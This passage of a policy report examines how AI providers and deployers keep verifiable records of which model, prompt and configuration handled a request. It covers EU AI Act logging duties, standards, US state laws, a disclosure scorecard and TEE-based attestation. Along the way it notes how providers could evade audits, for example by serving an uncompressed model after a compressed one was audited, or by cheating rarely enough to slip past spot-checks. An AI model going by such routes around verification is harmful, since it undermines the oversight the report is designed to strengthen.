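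Deleting an entry would break the chain, so *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content separately and computes the chain from digests and decisions. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction, and the chain still passes its check. The shop could then prove that 19ac5d paid $180 on 21 May, but it could no longer read the customer's message. If the customer had saved the conversation, the shop could hash that copy and compare the result with the recorded digest.

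As with the refund limit, a digest alone wouldn't hide a short value such as a phone number. The shop should add a secret random value before hashing, store that random value with the encrypted content, and delete both together.

The lookup's status, the release, the amount and the result of the permission check belong with the longer-lasting entries. The accountant's question came 111 days after the refund. If the shop had treated the lookup's status as part of the conversation and erased conversations after 90 days, nobody could have found the cause. The longer-lasting entries may still count as personal data while the refund identifier can be linked to a customer, so they need a deletion date too.

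### What the rules ask companies to keep

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't explicitly require any system to log which prompt or configuration was running.

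Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override both requirements. Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's control, so Article 26(6) doesn't require a deployer to keep a model provider's routing logs.

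Article 18 requires providers to keep documentation much longer, for ten years after a system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation includes the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Eight months after a disputed decision, an investigator might find the signed tests but no record of the run. These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 and August 2028.

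The *Transparency Chapter* of a voluntary EU code for providers of general-purpose models commits signatories to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release.

ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard for AI security, deals with prompts directly. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

- Developers shall create an audit trail that covers the operation and lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3).
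- Developers, operators and those who control the data shall have tools to track, authenticate and version their assets (5.2.1-2).
- Operators shall log system and user actions to support investigations (5.4.2-1).
- Developers should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration (5.2.4-3).

The last item would help most when an assistant suddenly misbehaves, but it is only a recommendation. An auditor could argue that the first item already requires it, since a prompt's lifecycle includes its edits. The standard also calls for organisations to delete configuration details securely when they retire a system (5.5.1-2), so a team should decide beforehand what to archive. Only the AI Act's own harmonised standards can create a presumption of compliance with the Act, so following ETSI's standard doesn't create one. European Parliament Research counted one harmonised standard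 by October 2026, on quality management.

Other standards are less specific about prompts. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Under its control A.6.2.8, the organisation decides when to log events, but must log them at least while the system is in use. Organisations can exclude a control if they justify the exclusion, and a certificate shows that a management process exists but does not identify any release. In an August 2025 concept paper, the US standards agency NIST proposed control overlays that would adapt its general security catalogue, SP 800-53, to AI uses such as single agents and teams of agents. The catalogue's control CM-3 already covers reviewing, approving and recording configuration changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's voluntary AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives, including groups on change control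 and on logging.

The Australian Government's *Statement 7* comes closest to the accountant's question. It says agencies must capture the information used to generate a decision, apply version control to models, data and training settings, and record officials' approvals of them (criterion 18). Agencies should also give users a simple way to see the version of each component at the time of a decision (criterion 19), and put a commit hash in audit logs to identify the state of all the elements (criterion 21). The hash saves space in the same way as a run manifest that points to a release. However, criterion 18 doesn't mention prompts or tools, and it exempts third-party software products.

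### State laws on frontier models

Three US states have laws regulating the developers of the most powerful models. None of these laws would apply to the refund shop, but they affect what records its model provider has to keep.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Unredacted versions of published documents | Kept for five years | Kept for five years | Kept for five years |
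| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028, for large developers |

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of New York's law dropped an audit requirement. Large developers will instead send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Davis Polk.

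According to Wilson Sonsini, a developer in Illinois hires its own auditor and must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly gives a state body access to the unredacted report.

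An audit of this kind might not answer the accountant's question if someone asked it about the provider. A developer could follow its framework faithfully and still be unable to show which snapshot, prompt and classifiers handled a given request. The audit would check whether it can show this only to the extent that the framework covers it. But if the framework sets a threshold for retesting a modified model, the auditor can check whether the developer applied it to changes that the public never saw.

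### What an outsider can check

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much providers disclose after release. Its 29 questions fall into seven groups: version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs, retirement, links between safety evaluations and versions, reproducibility, and outside monitoring. Most questions are worth one point and some numerical ones are worth up to three, for a maximum score of 37.

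The nine providers averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI had the highest total, 23, and Meta the lowest, 8. Cohere scored 22 out of a lower maximum because it had no comparable chatbot. It earned 62.9% of the points available to it, compared with 62.2% for OpenAI.

One person did all the scoring, so differences of a point or two mean little. However, Abraham and Bucknall stored a source, date and quotation for each score, more than 270 pieces of evidence in all, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. They also searched for counterexamples when every provider got zero on a question. Meta's score needs extra caution because its API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. A low score doesn't imply bad conduct, since a provider may keep excellent records and publish none of them.

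Providers announce new models more reliably than changes to existing ones. Eight of the nine providers publish a changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. Only three or four document changes in a model's behaviour. The paper gives the number as four in the sentence and three in the code beside it, and none of its tables shows which is correct.

The largest gap is in linking test results to the systems customers use. Seven providers publish numerical safety results and six compare versions, so the problem isn't a lack of testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request models by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't connect the two sets of names.

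Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 confirms that Anthropic tested the final released snapshot. But some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest found across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, as long as the card labels those figures clearly.

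No provider got the point for letting an outsider match a served model to its evaluation, but this result depends on a strict reading of the scoring guide. The criterion is whether someone can connect the two using public information, and a customer of Opus 4.7 could arguably do so by name. Abraham and Bucknall refuse the point because the name in a response is only the provider's unverified claim. The zero therefore means that no provider offers proof of the match, though some customers may still be able to find the right report.

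No provider ties its usage policy to a particular model version. This gap matters less, because a usage policy sets rules for users, which can reasonably be the same for every model. A dated archive of old policies would serve an investigator nearly as well.

Results for chatbots are harder to use because none of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. A regulator who finds a fault in the chatbot can't tell whether it also affects businesses that use the API.

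The seven hosts, which serve models for other companies, answered four separate questions. Six scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Hosts with the same score can still differ widely. Replicate, which uses content hashes, and AWS Bedrock, which uses weaker identifiers, both scored three. Only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Microsoft's Azure applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

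Outsiders could fill these gaps by running their own tests, including the black-box methods that detect changes, but contracts can limit such testing. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have broader rules against competing products that could cover it. Cohere, which did well on disclosure, explicitly bans benchmarking, as does Together AI. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

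### Why providers hold back, and what could change

Besides cost and lost flexibility, providers have legally recognised reasons for secrecy. New York's law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Technical disclosures also carry risks, such as model theft. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, asks providers to return token probabilities, especially for open-weight and less advanced models, where theft is less of a worry.

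These reasons apply well to weights, classifier thresholds and perhaps the text of prompts. They are weak grounds for withholding a snapshot's name or the date of a change, neither of which tells a thief or a fraudster much. The possible remedies differ mainly in how much an outsider still has to take on trust:

| Remedy | What outsiders gain | Main cost | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
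| Published prompts | They can read the instructions and see edits | Helps people who want to get around the instructions | That the provider serves the prompt it publishes |
| Snapshot names in system cards | They know which model the results describe | Very little | That the name still leads to that model |
| Auditor access | An expert examines confidential records | Fees, staff time and the risk of leaks | The auditor, and that the provider shows everything |
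| Hardware-backed proof | Evidence of which code and model ran | Special hardware, and new reference values after updates | The chip maker, and whoever reviewed the code |

Publishing prompts lets thousands of people look for a bad instruction, but they can find it only if the published file matches the text the model receives, as xAI's July 2025 incident suggests.

Naming the snapshot is the obvious first step, and OpenAI could have fixed the GPT-5 problem by doing so in one line of its system card. A snapshot name doesn't cover system prompts, filters or serving software, so a fuller record would list those too, with digests for the confidential ones. An auditor could later ask for the originals and check them against the digests.

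An auditor can see far more, but usually for a short time. The best use of that time may be to run the backward check described earlier on a provider's scale. The auditor would choose several dates at random, ask which configuration was handling requests on each, and trace it back to its evaluation and approval. The auditor shouldn't announce the dates in advance, because the provider could then tidy up its records. Under Illinois law, the developer chooses and hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, though the law does have rules on independence and conflicts of interest.

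### Hardware-backed proof

Some processors can prove to an outsider what software they have loaded. They use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The processor loads the code and settings into the isolated area and computes a hash of them, called a measurement.
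2. An outsider sends a fresh random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of code which someone has reviewed.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The developer uploads an encrypted model and the auditor uploads encrypted tests, so neither has to reveal them to the other. The tests run inside the TEE, which publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the tests to the result. When the same model later answers a user, another statement can link the answer to that audit. A customer could then confirm that the model answering them is the one that was audited, which no provider in the scorecard lets them do.

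The audit can run only on smaller models, which seriously limits the design. A developer with a large model can compress it inside the TEE, have the compressed version audited and serve the full one. Others then have to assume that the audit result holds for the full model, even though a change in numerical precision can alter a model's answers. The proof is stronger when the developer serves the compressed version instead.

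Customers of the big cloud services can't get such proof through the ordinary API. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google and Amazon both sell isolated computing, but that neither Vertex AI nor Bedrock offers it to customers who call a model. A small company could run an open model on rented isolated machines, but it would have to manage its own servers.

Even then, a customer has to trust the chip maker's design and keys. The provider also keeps the machines in its own building, so it could physically tamper with them in ways a remote attacker could not. Every update to the serving software changes the measurement, so someone has to review the new code and publish a new reference value. The measurement covers only what the machine loaded at startup, so a system prompt that arrives with each request needs its own hash in the signed statement. Otherwise, the proof will be the same for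 releases 17 and 18.

Other methods avoid special hardware but prove less. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one that requires providers to return some of the model's internal values, which can reveal that a provider has substituted a cheaper model but not that it has made other changes. The paper also proposes AFTUNE, which adapts an older approach in which a provider commits to a record of its computation and an auditor rechecks randomly chosen pieces. Checking 30 pieces has a 96% chance of finding at least one false piece if a tenth are false, but only a 3% chance if one in a thousand is, so a provider that cheats rarely would probably not be caught.
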